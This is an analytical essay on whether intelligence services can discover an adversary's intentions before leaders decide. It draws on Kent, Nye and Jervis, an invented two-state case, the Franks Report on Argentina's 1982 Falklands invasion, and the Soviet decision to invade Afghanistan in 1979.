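# Whether adversary intentions exist to be discovered before leaders decide

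## What does it mean to say that an intention did not yet exist?

Intelligence services collect and interpret information about other states for their own leaders. Some of the work is counting forces, such as bombers, missiles, and divisions near a border. The rest is working out what a rival government is going to do, and the public mostly judges a service on this part. Grabo (2002) drew on a long career as a US analyst watching for signs of attack when she wrote *Anticipating Surprise*. She noted that politicians rarely complain about a bad count of enemy forces, but they do complain when nobody told them an attack was coming.

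Intelligence services deal with such questions in two main forms. One is the estimate, a considered judgement on a matter that the available evidence does not settle. Sherman Kent, who headed the board that produced the US government's national estimates, wrote in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) that estimators go beyond established fact with only analogy, extrapolation, logic and judgement to help them. Analysts search their files for relevant evidence, form hypotheses, check them against the evidence and rank those that remain by likelihood. In Kent's day a full estimate went through eight or more rounds of work and review. His colleagues finished fifty to eighty a year, while the people handling daily news put out about ten thousand items.

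Strategic warning is notice that a rival may take a major hostile step, given early enough for leaders to respond. Grabo regretted that the term has no single accepted definition, but specialists take it to mean the earliest notice an intelligence service can give, ideally weeks or months ahead. Tactical warning comes from radar or the front line once the attackers are moving. According to *Early Warning Revisited*, an Israeli military study written after the Hamas attack of October 2023, the Israeli army has traditionally understood early warning as the analysis of an enemy's intentions and capabilities. By that definition, a service that misses an intention has failed at half of its job.

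There is a defence available to the analysts. Perhaps the attacker had not yet made up its mind, in which case they missed nothing, because there was nothing there. In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. An intelligence service can find only what exists.
2. An intention to act exists only once someone has decided to act.
3. In many surprise attacks and other surprise moves, the government concerned decided late.
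4. So in those cases, until that late decision, there was no intention to find.

"Late" here means too late for warning to have done much good. The conclusion is about what there was to find. Showing that nobody deserves blame would require a further argument.

Of the three premises, only the one about late decisions is a claim of historical fact. Historians can test it case by case, with minutes, memoirs and captured files. The claim that an intention begins with a decision concerns the meaning of a word, and no archive will confirm or refute it. The opening premise looks too obvious to dispute, but a good deal hangs on "find". A spy who copies a document needs the document to exist. An analyst who forecasts a coup does not need the coup to have happened. So the premise holds for stealing and observing, and it does not hold for forecasting, which is what an estimate very often is. (How well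 anyone can forecast a choice that nobody has made is a separate question.)

Even the factual premise that an intention did not yet exist depends on the meaning of words, because nobody can date a decision without first settling what counts as one. The record of surprise attacks does not settle this. In *Strategic Surprise—Always?* (2024), written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, the researcher Azar Gat counted thirteen twentieth-century wars that opened with an attempt at strategic surprise, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. The attempt succeeded in all thirteen. Such consistent failure by the victims may mean that the task is impossible, but it does not show that the attackers were undecided, since Gat did not date their decisions and his explanations do not require an undecided attacker. Wars are rare, so an analyst who predicts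 peace is right almost every day. True signals arrive among thousands of misleading ones. Troops massing at a border may be there to attack, bluff, exercise or defend, and the victim can usually find a reassuring explanation. These problems could lead an intelligence service to miss an attack even if the enemy had decided on it a year before.

Grabo had little patience with the idea that an enemy might simply be undecided. She asked her readers to imagine the German High Command in the spring of 1944, looking across the Channel at the enormous Allied build-up in Britain and wondering whether the Allies had made up their minds. She thought it ridiculous to suppose that they had assembled such a force with no decision behind it. The example is extreme, as she said herself, so it shows only that "they may not have decided" can be a silly thing to say, not that it always is.

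### Things nobody knows

Kent's article contains the classic statement of the idea that some questions about a rival have no answer yet. He wrote the article to explain why his board had thought in 1962 that the Soviets were unlikely to put missiles in Cuba. In it, he sorted the statements in an estimate into three kinds.

Some statements are of indisputable fact. The Soviet Union had a long-range heavy jet bomber, the Bison, and Western observers had photographed it and timed it in flight. Others concern things that are knowable but unknown to us. Some Soviet official knew exactly how many Bisons there were, but American analysts did not, so they calculated the number. Such calculations could be well off. The year before, the analysts had raised their figure for another bomber, the Bear, by about fifteen per cent. The remaining statements concern things "not known to anyone at all".

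Kent's knowable class is broader than the bomber example suggests, because it includes facts that nobody knows. He put the population of Yemen in it, while admitting that nobody could supply the figure, either because nobody had tried to count or because those who had tried got different answers. Yemen still had a population, but no official in any capital knew the number, so a spy could not have stolen it. There can likewise be facts about a leader's character that nobody knows.

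Kent's examples of things not known to anyone fall into two groups. Some are largely outside human control, such as whether Ghana's president, Kwame Nkrumah, would still be around in two years, or in five. Others are within human control, but the people responsible have not yet decided. These included how many Blinders (a Soviet supersonic bomber) Moscow would have in five years, what sort of missile defence it would have, and what its stance in Cuba would be the next year. Kent suggested that the Soviet leaders might have put off such decisions and agreed to go "planless" for another six or eighteen months, or that they might have already made decisions they would drastically change within the year. He invited readers to ask almost anyone about their plans for a 1965 holiday, write down the answer, and ask again a year later.

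Only one of the two possibilities helps the defence. If the Soviet leaders have agreed to put off the decision, they have no intention about next year's bombers, and a spy in the room could report only that the question was still open, which would be useful for Washington to know. If they have decided and will later reverse themselves, an intention exists today, and the same spy could report the number they had chosen. That number will turn out wrong, but it will be a correct report of what they now intend. Kent was writing about future conduct, which is uncertain in both cases. The defence is about present intention, which leaders have once they decide, even if they may later change their minds.

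### Secrets and mysteries

Later writers called the two sides of Kent's contrast secrets and mysteries. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who had chaired the US National Intelligence Council, defined both terms for a commission on the intelligence agencies. In *Testimony of Joseph Nye* (1996), secrets are things you can steal, like the size of the warhead on a Soviet SS-20 missile. Stealing doesn't help with mysteries, because the people you would steal from don't know the answer either. His example was whether Boris Yeltsin would still be in power in Russia in a year, which Yeltsin himself didn't know.

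A question about a rival concerns a secret if a perfect spy, with access to every file, meeting and private conversation, could find the answer. It is a mystery if the spy would fail because nobody there had the answer.

Gregory Treverton, who had been vice chairman of the same council, preferred to speak of puzzles and mysteries. In Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles*, he explained that a puzzle, such as how many missiles the Soviets had and how accurate they were, has an answer even when you can't find it. A mystery has no definite answer yet, because the answer depends on the future interaction of many factors, some of them unknown. An analyst can only frame it by identifying the important factors and how they have interacted before. One of those factors may be the analyst's own state. In Treverton's account, terrorists adapt to the gaps in their target's defences, so the threat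 they pose depends partly on the target. Similarly, the intentions of a government that is waiting to see how firmly its neighbour will respond depend partly on that neighbour.

Treverton did not always keep to his own definition. He wrote that the plan for the attacks of 11 September 2001 was a mystery until the hijackers boarded the aircraft, because its clues were buried among too many other threat reports. But the hijackers had a plan and knew what it was, so by Nye's test it was a secret, though a badly hidden one that American agencies failed to pick out. If "mystery" covers both what nobody has decided and what analysts could not make out, it becomes far too easy to defend any intelligence failure by saying that the answer could not have been known.

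Authorities disagree about whether intentions are secrets or mysteries. Lord Butler of Brockwell led the British government's 2004 Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction, which followed the failure to find such weapons in Iraq. In a passage quoted on geopolitic.ro, he placed an enemy's intentions among the secrets, which are knowable even if unknown, alongside its order of battle (the list of its units and their strength). For Butler, the mysteries are what a leader truly believes and how that leader would react in certain circumstances, which an intelligence service can only judge. The American analysts Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson listed "the intentions of key actors" among the mysteries, next to the future direction of events, in a textbook passage that a blogger copied into *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021).

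Much of this disagreement is probably about what "intentions" means. Butler mentions intentions alongside the order of battle and seems to mean settled plans, which someone has made and could give away. Heuer and Pherson mention them alongside the future and seem to mean something closer to whatever the key actors will end up wanting to do. A government can have many intentions in one sense and none in the other.

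Butler draws the line slightly differently from Nye, though. A leader at least sometimes knows what he believes, so a confidant might learn it, and that makes it a secret by Nye's test, however well he keeps it. His reaction "in certain circumstances" is harder to classify. A spy can steal the answer if the leader has settled on a response and told his generals, but not if he has never considered the circumstances. In October 1950, as Grabo recounted, China's government went further and told the Indian ambassador in Beijing that Chinese forces would enter the Korean War if US and UN troops crossed the 38th parallel, the line dividing the two Koreas. A reaction that a government has stated in advance can hardly be unknowable, although the listener still has to judge whether to believe it.

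### One quarrel, from wish to order

People use the word "intention" for at least six different conditions, and an invented case helps to distinguish them. Suppose Velland holds the Orrin valley, which its neighbour Karsia lost in a war two generations ago. Velland also has a perfect spy in the Karsian capital.

For years the president of Karsia has had a **wish** to get the valley back, and he says so at dinner. The spy can report this accurately, but Velland would learn very little from the report, since Karsian presidents have wanted the valley for fifty years and have stayed at peace the whole time.

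The president also has a **disposition**, a standing tendency to act in certain ways under certain conditions. He cannot bear public humiliation, and if Velland humiliated him over the valley, he would very likely use force. He has never thought about this, and if asked, he might sincerely say that he would keep his temper. The disposition is there to be found, much as Yemen's population was, but no file records it and nobody in the palace could simply report it. The spy can report evidence, such as how the president treated a rival who mocked him or what he did in an earlier crisis, and Velland's analysts must infer the disposition from that.

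In January the Karsian general staff writes a contingency plan for seizing the valley in three days. The spy photographs every page. Velland now knows the routes, the units and the fuel requirements, but it still does not know whether Karsia will attack, because no one in Karsia has committed the country to it. General staffs plan for all sorts of wars. In March the army rehearses the plan near the border. Velland can see the rehearsal without a spy, but it would look much the same whether or not anyone meant to attack.

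On 12 May the Karsian cabinet resolves that the army will take the valley if talks over it have failed by September. This is a **conditional intention**. The commitment is real, with a date and people who know about it, so it is a secret that the spy can report to Velland word for word. Whether the talks will fail is a mystery that the spy cannot resolve, because no one in Karsia knows and the outcome depends partly on Velland's own negotiators.

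The talks collapse in early September. The president hesitates, and two ministers urge him to ask for another round. On 10 September he tells them that the attack will go ahead. This is the **decision**, the event that closes the open options. From then on Karsia has an intention in the strict sense, which is a settled commitment to act in a certain way, as distinct from a wish or an ability. The spy can report the intention that same evening, but even a perfect spy cannot promise that it will last. Grabo noted that real governments, too, may change their minds after firmly deciding on an action.

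On 28 September the army receives the **execution order**, the instruction to carry out the plan. Troops are to cross at dawn on 1 October. The spy can now report the time of the crossing, and Velland can prepare, though the president may still call the troops back the night before.

Real governments skip some of these stages and revisit others, and in some cases no one could point to a day like 10 September. But the case still shows where the defence has force. Before 12 May, Velland's spy could not have found a commitment to attack, and a critic who demanded one would be asking for something that did not exist. The spy could have found the wish and the plan, and good analysts might have inferred the disposition.

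### A wider meaning of intention

The word "intention" can also reasonably be used in a much looser sense than the strict one. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist who studied how governments misread each other, took a state's intention to consist of "the ways in which the state feels it will act" across a wide range of future contingencies (*Hypotheses on Misperception*, 1968). He added that these are usually not specific or well-developed plans.

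An intention of this kind is like a list of circumstances, each paired with the act expected of the state. The state would accept a compromise if its neighbour offered one, protest if the neighbour fortified the valley, and move in if the neighbour's government collapsed. A state always has such a list, mostly unwritten, and nobody has to decide anything for it to exist. If that is what an intention is, then Karsia had intentions about the valley for years, and the defence fails because its premise that intentions begin with decisions is false.

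Jervis knew, however, that the list has gaps. He conceded that a national or individual actor may, for many reasons, not know how he will act under given conditions, but said he could not deal with that problem there. Setting it aside was reasonable in a research note about misperception, but the defence depends on that very problem.

An actor may not know what it would do for either of two reasons. Its leaders may not have faced the question, or may have put it off like Kent's planless Soviets, so the entry is blank and nothing about them yet settles what they would do. Or their character and circumstances may already settle it without their realising. The Karsian president who believes he would keep his temper has an entry on his list, but it is wrong. A spy who could read his mind would bring back a sincere but misleading report, while an analyst in Velland who had never met him, but had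 studied how he behaved in earlier quarrels, might do better. Only a blank entry supports the defence, and it is hard to tell from outside whether an entry is blank or wrong.

The choice of meaning also changes the date of the decision, and so affects the one premise that looked like a plain matter of fact. Suppose Karsia attacks on 1 October as ordered, and historians later use the archives to work out when it decided. The decision came three days before the attack if they count from the execution order, three weeks before if they count from the president's words to his ministers, and about twenty weeks before if they count from the cabinet's resolution in May. Twenty weeks is enough time for Velland to call up its reserves or make a better offer at the talks.

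## Does a late decision excuse a government that was taken by surprise?

On 2 April 1982 Argentine forces seized the Falkland Islands, a British colony in the South Atlantic with about 1,800 inhabitants. Argentina, which calls them the Malvinas, had been pressing its claim at the United Nations since the 1960s. The heads of its army, navy and air force ruled the country as a junta. General Leopoldo Galtieri of the army had become president in December 1981, and Admiral Jorge Anaya led the navy, the service keenest on taking the islands. Britain defended the islands with 42 lightly armed marines and, in summer, the ice-patrol ship HMS Endurance, which it had announced it would withdraw. Britain's foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, resigned three days after the invasion.

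Margaret Thatcher's government asked six senior public figures, led by Lord Franks, to find out what had gone wrong before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982. The government had considered historians but chose politicians and public servants, an official historian recalled in The Strand Group's *The Benefit of Hindsight*. The six read every secret report on the islands from the start of 1981 to the invasion. Their *Falkland Islands Review* (Franks, Barber and colleagues, 1983) examines whether the government could have foreseen the invasion and whether it could have prevented it. Its answer to the first question rests on the argument that the junta decided too late for anyone to find out beforehand.

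### How the committee got from "did not" to "could not"

Franks and colleagues first went through the government's information day by day and concluded that it gave ministers no reason, before 31 March, to expect an invasion at the beginning of April. They also asked their witnesses, who included ministers, diplomats, the islands' governor and some islanders, and all of them said they had not thought one likely at any time up to the end of March.

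That shows only that nobody in London foresaw the invasion. To show that nobody could have foreseen it, the committee relied on the timing of the junta's decision. It said that everything that had come to light since the invasion suggested that the junta had decided "at a very late date". The Argentine fleet had been at sea for annual exercises, and on 28 March it sailed south with marines and troops aboard. But the committee thought the junta probably did not give the order to invade until 31 March, or possibly 1 April. According to press reports, the foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, said that the junta did not finally decide until seven in the evening, Buenos Aires time, on 1 April. The committee thought the likely reasons for the decision were a quarrel over the island of South Georgia and violent demonstrations in Buenos Aires on the night of 30 March.

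Paragraph 266 then concludes that the government had no warning of the decision to invade and, given the timing of that decision, "not only did not, but could not, have had earlier warning". It also concludes that the invasion of 2 April could not have been foreseen.

The last sentence claims more than the one before it. Even if nobody could have reported the decision any earlier, an analyst might still have forecast the invasion. The committee's key paragraph also treats "the decision to invade", "the actual order to invade" and what the junta "finally" decided as one event. An order on 1 April could have followed a decision made that day, a week earlier or a month earlier.

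The junta's timing was only part of the reason the government could not have had earlier warning. Britain had no satellite photographs of the Argentine forces and nobody watching military movements inside Argentina. In October 1981 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which produces the government's agreed assessments, told the collecting agencies that it needed more on Argentine intentions, but they got no extra resources. The committee accepted that direct coverage might have given some warning of the preparations, but thought such a long coastline would have been difficult to cover.

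### From the scrap merchants to the landing

The crisis began on 19 March, when Argentine scrap-metal workers landed on South Georgia, a separate British possession. They had a genuine contract to dismantle old whaling stations there, but they had come on a naval ship without the required clearance, and someone had raised an Argentine flag. The British government sent Endurance with marines to remove them, then ordered it to wait while diplomats looked for a quieter way to get them to leave.

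On the evening of 23 March, as Franks and colleagues recounted, Costa Méndez told the British ambassador that he welcomed Carrington's offer to let an Argentine ship collect the men. He had just discussed the matter with the junta. The Argentine Military Committee's *Actas No.2 “M”/82* (1982), the minutes of a meeting he attended that day, record that the commanders named the Malvinas operation "Azul" (Blue), approved a campaign plan with amendments and told Costa Méndez to prolong his negotiations with the ambassador. Three days later, British officials read intelligence that, as of 23 March, the Argentine government as a whole had no serious intention of invading.

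On 25 March London learned that Argentine warships had sailed to stop Endurance from taking the workers off. The junta's Military Committee met in Buenos Aires the next evening, and historians commonly date the decision to this meeting. La Nación's *Necesidad política, decisión militar* quotes the junta's reasons, including defending Argentina's position on South Georgia and preventing Britain from militarising the islands. The British embassy knew that the commanders were meeting about South Georgia and expected an answer about the workers. Costa Méndez had agreed to summon the ambassador afterwards but did not. On 27 March the ambassador told London that he feared the Argentines had been "playing us along".

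Franks and colleagues recount the remaining days. On 29 March Thatcher and Carrington decided to send a nuclear-powered submarine, which would arrive by 13 April. Intelligence that day indicated that Argentina was preparing an amphibious force and meant to scout a beach on the Falklands. According to the same reports, Argentina would stop short of a full invasion and probably occupy an outlying island. On 30 March Carrington and a defence minister wrote to Thatcher that there was "no sign" of the Argentines preparing to invade.

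On the morning of 31 March the intelligence group for Latin America assessed, at very short notice, that the junta's intentions were not known and that Argentina probably did not want to be the first to use force. By early evening officials were showing the defence secretary, John Nott, a new report that Argentina had set a time early on 2 April for action. They considered this, together with the earlier reports, a positive indication that Argentina intended to invade. Thatcher met Nott at the House of Commons, and just before nine o'clock she asked President Reagan to get an assurance from Galtieri that there would be no landing.

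The assessment of 1 April is the strangest document in the sequence. It judged that the Argentine force could attack by about the middle of the next day, apparently at Port Stanley, the capital. It also said that no intelligence suggested that the junta had taken a decision to invade. As a statement about the files this may have been true. As a guide for ministers it was not much use, because the fleet was a day away and someone had set a time. (Grabo's German generals, looking across the Channel at the Allied armies, could have written the same sentence.)

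According to another intelligence report that day, Argentina's military leaders had decided at the end of March to invade unless Britain made a constructive proposal by the end of the week, meaning a firm agreement to discuss the transfer of sovereignty within a set period. This bears directly on the argument of the committee, whose own evidence therefore includes a conditional intention that predates the evening on which Costa Méndez said the junta finally decided. Galtieri at first refused to take Reagan's telephone call, and when he did take it, he left Reagan with the impression that he was committed to armed conflict. In the early hours of 2 April, London learned that the orders to occupy the islands had gone out the previous day.

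### The date and the danger

Critics attacked the verdict almost at once. When the government presented the report to the House of Lords on 18 January 1983, Lord Cledwyn of the Labour opposition asked whether ministers had misjudged or neglected public reports from Argentina that something would happen in 1982 (Hansard, 1983). A week later in the Commons, the Labour leader, Michael Foot, moved an amendment accusing the government of failing to respond to "a risk of invasion which it knew to exist". The debate was largely about how much the government had known (Hansard, 1983).

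David Owen, a former foreign secretary, pointed to the Joint Intelligence Committee's assessment of July 1981. The committee said that Argentina would prefer to get the islands peacefully and would probably begin with diplomatic and economic pressure. In the final paragraph, it added that if Argentina lost hope of a peaceful transfer, there would be a high risk of forcible measures. Argentina might then act swiftly and without warning, and a full-scale invasion could not be ruled out. The junta behaved much as the committee had warned it might. Nine months before the landing, the committee had described how Argentina was disposed to act, and it could do so even if nobody in Buenos Aires had yet decided anything.

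Other members questioned Thatcher about a note she had written on a telegram of 3 March about threats in the Argentine press. The note said that "we must make contingency plans". Tam Dalyell asked how the crisis could then have come out of the blue on 31 March, and Denis Healey asked whether her request had been idle. Thatcher replied, fairly, that a possible danger some months off is quite different from an imminent invasion, but she conceded that she had seen the possible danger.

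The journalist Simon Jenkins put the objection most sharply in The Spectator (1987). He noted that the report repeatedly refers to the invasion "on 2 April", which draws attention away from a larger invasion that Vice-Admiral Lombardo had been planning to take place between May and July. The navy brought it forward because of South Georgia and the threat of British submarines, and the weather determined the exact date. Jenkins called it "an extraordinary sleight of hand" for the committee to confine itself to the date, because it could then acquit ministers of failing to predict something that no one could have predicted.

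He was a little unfair, because the committee did examine how likely an invasion had seemed, later in the same chapter, and found a misjudgment. Franks and colleagues said that the Foreign Office had underrated the importance of Argentina's timetable, had been too reassured by earlier threats that came to nothing, and had expected Argentina to escalate in an orderly way. They thought the Foreign Office's view was reasonable at the time and blamed no individual for it. But paragraph 266, which the government read out to Parliament in full, included only the committee's answer about the date and not its finding of a misjudgment.

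### What the Argentine papers add

If the junta brought its invasion forward, it must already have been planning one, and the Argentine record supports this. In December 1981 Anaya ordered his staff to prepare a plan to occupy the islands, based on one from the 1960s. According to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Malvinas Special Commission files* (2022), the junta formed a group in great secrecy in January 1982 to plan the invasion, and its members wrote their papers by hand for extra security. The junta had the group's directive in front of it on the evening of 26 March. Accounts differ on when the junta originally meant to be ready. Jenkins gives May to July, while others say towards the end of the year.

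According to a staff diary in the Argentine government's *Informe Operación Rosario (2)*, the navy's file on the landing, news of the trouble on South Georgia made the planners worry about losing strategic surprise, and their admiral told them to speed up. The diary's mid-March entries record the staff moving into a marine battalion's war room. When part of the battalion embarked for amphibious training, one captain stayed ashore to plan its role in the operation.

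The minutes of 23 March describe plans for life after the landing in surprising detail. The Argentine Military Committee wanted schools on the islands to start teaching Argentine history, civics and Spanish immediately. Spanish would be the official language, and the islanders' standard of living would rise to the Argentine level. These plans don't prove that the junta had committed itself, since planners can prepare for an occupation that never happens. The instruction to prolong the talks is stronger evidence of commitment, but a government keeping its options open might also have given it.

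The junta certainly had a plan before 26 March, but it is not certain that it intended to carry it out. The best case for a conditional intention concerns the navy alone. Franks and colleagues reported that a British defence intelligence officer circulated a summary of recent reports on 10 March. These indicated that the navy would press for military action if there was no tangible progress by the end of June, but that neither Galtieri nor the army was thinking that way. The officer saw no reason to believe that the navy would win the others over. The junta as a whole had not agreed to the navy's position at that point, but it seems to have done so two weeks later.

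In December 1982 Argentina's junta created the Rattenbach Commission, under Lieutenant General Benjamín Rattenbach, to assess how the country's leaders had conducted the war. The commission's conclusions were so damning that the junta hid all thirteen copies of its report, according to the Archivo Provincial de la Memoria. The government formally declassified the report only in 2012. Jenkins complained that the CIA could have given Franks a copy, but Franks signed his own report on 31 December 1982, and Rattenbach didn't deliver his until the following September. The British committee's dates are forgivable because it lacked the best evidence about the junta, but that is a poor reason to keep relying on them.

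Lawrence Freedman, who wrote Britain's official history of the campaign, dates the decision to 26 March and attributes it to the sudden crisis over South Georgia. His account supports the committee on one point, that the junta decided late and under pressure. Accounts still differ on whether the navy engineered the crisis. Jenkins and La Nación say that it was involved in the scrap merchants' expedition, while Franks and colleagues found no evidence that it had planned the affair.

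But the date of 26 March also makes the committee's "could not" false as it stands. The junta's members knew what they intended from that evening, five days before the report reached Nott on 31 March. During those days the intention was a secret and no longer a mystery, so a well-placed spy could have reported it.

Those five days would have been too few to put a fleet in place. Franks and colleagues estimated that submarines needed about two weeks to reach the islands and surface ships about three, so 5 March was roughly the last day a deterrent force could have sailed in time. Diplomacy needed less time. Reagan reached Galtieri only hours before the landing, and with the extra days he might have spoken to him before the Argentine fleet sailed south. Jenkins reported that some Argentine naval officers insisted years later that an unmistakable threat of retaliation could have stopped the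 operation in its last days. Nobody can test that claim, and the officers had an interest in making it.

### The defenders' reply

Ministers had a better defence than the one in paragraph 266. In the Commons debate, Thatcher reviewed two decades of the dispute (Hansard). Argentine newspapers had called for invasion in 1974. In 1976 an Argentine vessel fired on a British research ship, and both countries withdrew their ambassadors. In 1977 the Argentine navy seized Soviet and Bulgarian fishing boats in Falklands waters, and the Joint Intelligence Committee warned of a high risk that Argentina would use force if talks broke down. None of this led to an invasion. Thatcher said that past assessments had always ended by saying an invasion could not be discounted, and that the July 1981 assessment said the same.

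Her new foreign secretary, Francis Pym, added on the second day that the evidence had pointed to trouble in the second half of 1982 and that the negotiations were still alive in March (Hansard). Keeping a submarine off the islands for months would have been costly. If word of it had leaked, Argentina might have attacked while Britain could not resist.

This argument makes a lot of sense. Ministers learn little about when to act from a warning that analysts repeat for years without an invasion, and sending ships can provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. But it differs from the committee's argument. On this view, ministers knew of the danger and were reasonable to treat it as distant, a defence that would be equally sound if the junta had decided in January.

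The excuse also has a weak point, because the July assessment made the danger depend on something British ministers were unusually well placed to judge. Argentina would become much more dangerous if it lost hope of getting the islands by negotiation, and ministers knew what they had to offer. By September 1981 this was almost nothing. Carrington had turned down a campaign to win the islanders over to leaseback, under which Argentina would gain sovereignty and Britain would go on running the islands for a time. He told colleagues that they could do little beyond keeping some sort of negotiation going. The ambassador in Buenos Aires protested that this was no strategy, only "a general Micawberism", after the Dickens character who waits for something to turn up. Even without intelligence from inside the junta, ministers could see that Argentina was close to losing hope of a negotiated transfer.

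A late decision can therefore excuse a government for failing to predict the date of an invasion, but it doesn't excuse overlooking the danger of one. Franks and his colleagues partly recognised this. They thought that the government should have reversed its decision to withdraw Endurance, and that it could have helped if ministers had reviewed the policy together in the autumn of 1981. The cabinet's defence committee did not meet on the Falklands between January 1981 and the day before the invasion. Franks and his colleagues were also surprised that the events of early 1982 had not prompted a fresh intelligence assessment. The Latin America group had met eighteen times since July 1981 without discussing the islands. They found no reasonable basis for claiming that any of these steps would have prevented the invasion, and perhaps none would have. But ministers and analysts could have taken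 all of them on the strength of the July 1981 assessment, when nobody in Buenos Aires had yet set a date.

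## Can a decision for war form over months with no single moment of choice?

Historians can trace the Argentine junta's decision to invade the Falklands to a meeting on a specific evening, even though the Franks Report dated it several days too late. The Soviet decision to invade Afghanistan in December 1979 is much harder to date. Soviet leaders discussed sending troops in March and decided against it. They sent one battalion in the summer, several more units in early December and an army at Christmas. People close to these events still disagree about when the leaders decided to invade.

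The invasion surprised almost everyone in the US government, and many officials blamed the intelligence services. In *Predicting the Soviet Invasion of Afghanistan*, Douglas MacEachin reviewed the record to find out what had gone wrong. He was judging his own colleagues, since he had run the CIA's analytical branch in the 1990s and was among those telephoned in December 1979 about drafting a warning. He wrote in late 2001, when most of the original reports were still secret, and relied heavily on an official post-mortem from 1980, but he could also compare American thinking at the time with what Soviet papers show.

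### A refusal, with divisions at the border

Afghan communists seized power in April 1978. Their leader, Nur Mohammad Taraki, and his deputy, Hafizullah Amin, soon drove a rival communist faction under Babrak Karmal into exile. The new government's forced reforms and mass arrests set off a revolt in the countryside. In March 1979 part of the garrison of Herat, the main city of the north-west, joined the rebels, and Taraki asked Moscow for troops.

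The Politburo, the committee of party leaders that governed the Soviet Union, discussed his request over three days. The Cold War International History Project's *Documents on the Soviet Invasion of Afghanistan* (2001) includes the transcript. On Saturday 17 March everyone agreed they must not lose Afghanistan. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, said they must not lose it even though the world would call them aggressors. Dmitri Ustinov, the defence minister, had two plans ready. One would put an airborne division into Afghanistan in one day and station two more divisions at the border. The other would send two divisions straight in.

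On Sunday the same men said the opposite. Andropov now thought that only Soviet troops could sustain the Afghan revolution, and that sending them was an unacceptable risk. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, said the Soviet army would be fighting the Afghan people, and he expected an invasion to wreck years of work on détente, the easing of tension with the West. MacEachin inferred that the leaders had talked between the sessions and learned what Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, thought. Brezhnev appeared on Monday and approved the refusal to send troops, saying that "the time is not right" to become entangled in the war. In April, according to Gregory's *Lenin's Brain*, the Politburo accepted a report that unequivocally opposed using ground troops.

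A perfect spy in the Politburo would have accurately reported on Saturday that the leaders were leaning towards war and on Sunday that they had ruled it out.

Preparations continued after the refusal. The Politburo let Ustinov move two divisions to the border, and on Monday he asked to hold exercises there, while assuring his colleagues that he did not support sending troops. American intelligence soon saw both divisions he had named calling up reservists and leaving their barracks. Each normally had between a tenth and a third of its full strength of 12,500 men, and some analysts thought the activity almost unprecedented. CIA assessments nevertheless concluded that Moscow would be "most reluctant" to send large ground forces, which fairly described what the Politburo had just decided. In the terms used so far, the Soviet Union had a contingency plan and a strong disposition not to let Afghanistan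 go, but no intention to invade.

### Getting rid of Amin

In late June a commission of Gromyko, Andropov, Ustinov and the party official Boris Ponomarev recommended sending an airborne battalion, posing as maintenance staff, to protect Soviet aircraft at Bagram, an air base north of Kabul. The commission also wanted a KGB detachment in Kabul, disguised as embassy personnel, and a military intelligence unit at Bagram from August. The Politburo approved the battalion the next day. American analysts spotted it in July and concluded that it was there to guard the air base, which was the commission's own reason for sending it. MacEachin described these units as the start of a gradual infiltration that eventually gave the invaders a bridgehead. The units did have that effect, but it doesn't follow that anyone sent them for that purpose.

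The Soviet leaders came to want Amin gone, and their diplomats hardly hid it. Vasily Safronchuk, a Soviet diplomat in Kabul, told American officials that Moscow was looking for a way to replace Amin. In July the East German ambassador said the Soviets would use force if they had to. According to Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who later brought his notes to the West, the KGB argued in a report of 1 September that Amin must be removed, and Brezhnev's staff drew on the report for his meeting with Taraki in Moscow nine days later.

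On 13 September the Politburo instructed its representatives in Kabul not to arrest Amin with "our own battalion force", because this would be direct interference in Afghan affairs. MacEachin found it revealing that the Politburo thought the instruction necessary. The next day guards at the presidential palace shot at Amin as he arrived to see Taraki. Amin escaped, took power within two days and had Taraki killed in October.

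In mid-September, then, Soviet leaders intended to get rid of Amin, but not with Soviet soldiers. After the attempt failed, even their wish to remove him seems to have weakened for a few weeks. Gromyko and Ustinov recommended dealing with him as the man in charge. Brezhnev told the Politburo on 20 September that he expected no major change in relations with Afghanistan. On 4 October he told Erich Honecker, the East German leader, that he disliked some of Amin's methods but would keep supporting Afghanistan.

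The mood in Moscow changed later that month. Brezhnev had embraced Taraki there only weeks before Amin had him killed, and he took the murder as a personal humiliation. On 27 October Amin met alone for forty minutes with an American diplomat, Archer Blood. The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, identifies the murder and this meeting as the two events that most alarmed Moscow. The KGB feared that Amin would switch to the American side, as Egypt's president Anwar Sadat had done earlier in the decade. Blood had seen no sign of this and was not sure why Amin wanted better relations.

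Georgy Kornienko, Gromyko's deputy at the foreign ministry, recalled in *When and Why the Decision to Send Troops to Afghanistan Was Made* (1994) that between March and October the two men often agreed that sending troops would be impermissible. Then, some time after Taraki's death, Gromyko stopped discussing the question with him.

On 29 October the commission advised its colleagues to keep working with Amin and give him no reason to suspect they distrusted him. If facts emerged to show that he was turning against the Soviet Union, it would come back with further proposals. The commission promised only to make proposals, which falls short of a conditional intention to invade. MacEachin thought a plan to replace Amin was probably already taking shape, because the KGB had brought Karmal to Moscow at about this time. Such a plan would not necessarily have involved sending an army.

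### Late November to Christmas

In an article republished by the Cold War International History Project, the historian Odd Arne Westad reconstructed the last weeks before the invasion from documents and a 1995 conference of former officials. By his account, Andropov and Ustinov decided in late November that they would have to both invade and kill Amin. They could not commit the Soviet Union alone, so they worked to win over Brezhnev, who was chronically ill, and to keep doubters out of the discussion. Karen Brutents, a party official, was drafting an opinion against intervention when Brezhnev's foreign-policy adviser telephoned, asked whether he was suggesting that they give Afghanistan to the Americans, and hung up. The Politburo's papers did not include Brutents's opinion.

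In early December Andropov sent Brezhnev a handwritten letter warning that Amin might turn to the West. He reported that Karmal's group had a plan to overthrow Amin and had asked for help, including military help if needed. Andropov thought the two Soviet battalions already in Kabul were "entirely sufficient", so their presence had become part of the argument for a coup. He added that it would be wise to have a larger force near the border as a precaution.

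Ustinov wanted 75,000 men, partly in case the Afghan army resisted, and Andropov gave way on 6 December. That day the Politburo also approved sending a 500-man unit to guard Amin's residence, as Amin had been requesting. MacEachin concluded that Moscow used the request as cover to bring in the soldiers who would overthrow him. If MacEachin was right, even a spy who read the Politburo's most secret papers could have reported in good faith that Moscow was protecting Amin.

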